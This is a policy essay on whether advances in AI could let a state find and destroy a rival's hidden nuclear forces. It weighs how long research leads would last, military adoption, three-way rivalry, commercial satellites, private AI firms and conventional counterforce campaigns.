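The prediction about Russia is the least convincing. A poorer country can still make a first strike too risky, and it can do so in many ways that need no advanced AI, such as putting netting over roads or driving launchers faster. Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet have had little success in coercing it on issues it cares about.

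A large arsenal also gives a country more margin for error in protecting its warheads. Even if a sudden advance in AI let an attacker destroy 99 percent of Russia's deployed warheads, about 18 would survive. China has much less margin because its arsenal is smaller.

### How long would a lead last?

Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by about seven months. He is unsure who will be ahead in the 2030s, because slower AI progress would give China more time to benefit from its stronger industry.

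If AI made research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would amount to nearly six years of research at the old pace. But if the leader then needed three to five years to build missile defences, its rival would have AI as good as the system that designed them long before they were finished. The rival would have about two and a half to four and a half years to use that AI to develop decoys, harder-to-intercept missiles or ways to attack the satellites. The leader's AI would have improved further by then, but its factories would still be building a design the rival had had time to study.

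Software is different because the leading country could use it almost at once. A seven-month lead might be long enough to locate launchers that the rival didn't know were exposed, but it would leave very little time to test the program, gain a president's confidence in it and decide to start a nuclear war.

A lead might also grow. Pimpale expects better AI to speed up AI research, which would help whoever was already ahead. He suspects that companies stay close to each other today partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, and governments could stop that.

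Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a lead of one or two steps would be decisive. A country at level 30 of AI capability, counting successive levels, might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Staying that far ahead would be hard, because a rival can train its own model on the leader's outputs, sabotage the leader's projects or steal the model itself. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at security level 2 or 3 out of 5, where level 5 can withstand a priority operation by a well-resourced state.

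Pruet and colleagues accept that AI could improve security and that a series of better algorithms could produce a large lead. A stolen model also needs chips to run on, so a leader with ten times as much computing power as the thief could run ten times as many copies and try many more ideas. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether that would let the leader make discoveries decisively faster. In a project held up by sea trials, the extra copies would mostly be waiting for results.

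A state may not know that it has fallen behind. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute, compares this with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American and British aircraft detected the test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior American officials still didn't want to believe it had happened. An advance in AI would leave no such particles, and Rehman expects leads in finding or hiding nuclear forces to be short and hard to judge at the time.

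That uncertainty is dangerous even if no lead turns out to be decisive. Pruet and colleagues argue that a trailing state has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, but much more reason if it expects its rival to make a sudden leap. The trailing state would have to act before the leap, based on a forecast that might be wrong.

### Can AI do the research?

The evidence on whether AI can do research is mixed and depends heavily on the kind of research. AI has already made new discoveries in mathematics and physics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that a gap is growing between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended tasks without them. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

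That result is a reason to doubt that AI can already run a research programme alone, but it may not hold as models improve, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as they do. Research could speed up a great deal even without full automation, because a team that chose its own questions but left the programming, calculations and design to AI would get through far more work.

The search for nuclear forces involves both kinds of task. A computer can score attempts to pick a submarine's noise out of recordings, at least when analysts know which recordings contain a submarine, but it can't score a decision about which of twenty ideas for a new sensor deserves an expensive sea trial. AI is therefore likely to improve the analysis of existing data before it produces new kinds of sensor. This is bad for countries trying to hide their forces, because better analysis gives them the least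 warning.

Forecasts for physical science differ much more. Microsoft's chief executive has said the company aims to compress the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, the same tenfold speed-up as in the submarine scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor have warned that AI might instead slow science, by making such good predictions from wrong theories that researchers keep those theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues reviewed the evidence in February 2026 and found very few measurements of AI's effect on science. They thought the case for a substantial effect was getting stronger, but saw no sound way to project that effect.

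They also describe one way such research could matter at sea. AI is helping the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use outside a laboratory. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote. If AI found the right material, people would still have to make it in quantity, build sensors from it and test them in a noisy sea.

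### How quickly could armed forces use it?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think how fast it transforms society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but spread slowly. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military's problem is absorbing the technology, and that having plenty of it available is no use if the military can't do so.

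This argument is strongest for weapons that need new factories, trained crews and years of production, and weaker for target-finding software, which an agency can upgrade quickly. Acting on the software's results would take longer, since targeteers, commanders and the president would all have to trust them.

Winter-Levy expects testing, military doctrine and political approval to lag behind even very fast progress in AI. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders didn't think the public would accept it. That is weak evidence about a future lead, because the United States had few bombs at first and faced no Soviet nuclear weapons that it urgently needed to destroy.

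Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed with him, said a sudden acceleration in AI "could really change the calculus". Both think dangerous periods could occur whenever one side's technology improves faster than the other can adapt. They think a slow bureaucracy on the hider's side could cause such a period as easily as fast research on the seeker's, and that organisational delay protects a hider only if the hider responds faster than the seeker attacks.

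### Several nuclear rivals

The Cold War contest was mainly between two countries. The Irregular Warfare Center describes a three-way competition today, in which the United States, Russia and China are all adding AI to their nuclear infrastructure without agreeing on what human control should mean in practice.

It mostly helps the hider if the attacker has several rivals. The attacker has to hold warheads back to deter the others, and if it wants to dominate the world, it has to disarm them all. If it has an independent 80 percent chance of disarming each rival, its chance of disarming all of them is 64 percent with two rivals and 41 percent with four. A Chinese attack on the United States would also risk retaliation from Britain and France, which are bound by NATO's promise of collective defence. Pimpale thinks it extremely unclear whether they would keep that promise, but China couldn't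 safely ignore the possibility that they would.

The hider can also get help from another country. If the United States had a large lead over Russia but a small one over China, China could supply Russia with AI to protect its launchers. China and Russia could also cooperate as seekers. Rehman notes in a Modern War Institute article that Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow passages. Russia could do the same elsewhere and share what it learned.

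Three-way rivalry makes it harder to agree on how many weapons are enough. If Washington wanted to match Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads and China's 620 combined, it would need about 2,420. Moscow, using the same rule, would then want about 3,040. All three countries can match the other two combined only if they all have zero. Larger arsenals would be harder to destroy in a first strike, so this too favours the side hiding its weapons, though it would also mean an arms race.

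Small nuclear states get less protection from having several powers around them. Bracken argues that advanced technology is spreading to many countries that once had little access to it, so a state such as North Korea may have to hide its nuclear forces from several countries at once.

### Commercial satellites and private AI firms

Commercial satellites help the seeker. In the Cold War, a constellation able to watch a whole country would have been an unmistakable government project. Now a company can launch thousands of satellites for ordinary business, and a government can buy their data or ask for changes to the next batch. Pimpale imagines a secret ability to turn Starlink, SpaceX's communications network, into a constellation of radar satellites, but offers no evidence that anyone can do this. If it were possible, the hider would get almost no warning, because the satellites would already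 be in orbit.

He also suggests that a state could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as a data centre in space, and recommends developing ways to inspect suspicious satellites. Inspections would help against weapons, but it would be much harder to show that a communications satellite's software couldn't also be used for tracking. The commercial market also helps the hider, which can buy images of its own launchers to see which disguises work, although the seeker may have better images than the ones on sale.

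Private AI firms, on the other hand, have so far tended to help the hider by shortening leads. The scientists who built the first atomic bombs worked in isolation for governments, but today's AI researchers move between companies. Some firms publish their models for anyone to use, and firms keep valuable secrets on corporate networks that foreign spies can attack. A country that can't train the best AI may still get something close to it a few months later.

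Because private companies are investing so heavily in AI, a government could gain a powerful research tool without a large military programme that its rivals could see in the budget. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and report that large technology companies were spending several times that on computing infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon planned to spend about $140 billion in 2025 on all its research, development and testing.

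Whether private ownership continues to help the hider depends on how governments treat the companies. Rehman notes that Washington could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make them support the military in a war with China. If it also restricted who could work for them and what they could publish, its lead would probably last longer. But a company might resist or withhold a technology the government wanted, which would be a new kind of obstacle for a state planning a first strike.

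### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Accurate conventional weapons help the side trying to find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces, because leaders would be more willing to use them than nuclear weapons. Moscow had long said that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* stresses that Ukraine attacked Russia's bombers anyway in Operation Spider Web. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but that may be weak evidence of how it would react to losing most of its missiles or submarines.

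An attacker using conventional weapons could also destroy a nuclear force gradually. Suppose that in a war over Taiwan, China had 132 intercontinental mobile launchers and the United States destroyed 2 percent of those remaining each day. China would lose two or three launchers on the first day, but only about 72 would be left after 30 days and about 39 after 60. It could lose most of the force without facing a single attack that clearly called for nuclear retaliation.

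A slow campaign would give China time to learn how the Americans were finding its launchers, and the launchers that survived would probably be the best hidden. But China would also have to decide whether to fire before it lost the ability to.

Countries without nuclear weapons can also attempt counterforce with conventional weapons. South Korea already plans to attack North Korea's nuclear forces with conventional missiles, and Rehman asks in his Modern War Institute article what would happen if South Korea acquired much better AI for tracking and targeting. It would have a better chance of limiting the damage from a North Korean attack. But North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". A successful South Korean strike on North Korean command posts could therefore set off the nuclear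 attack it was meant to prevent.
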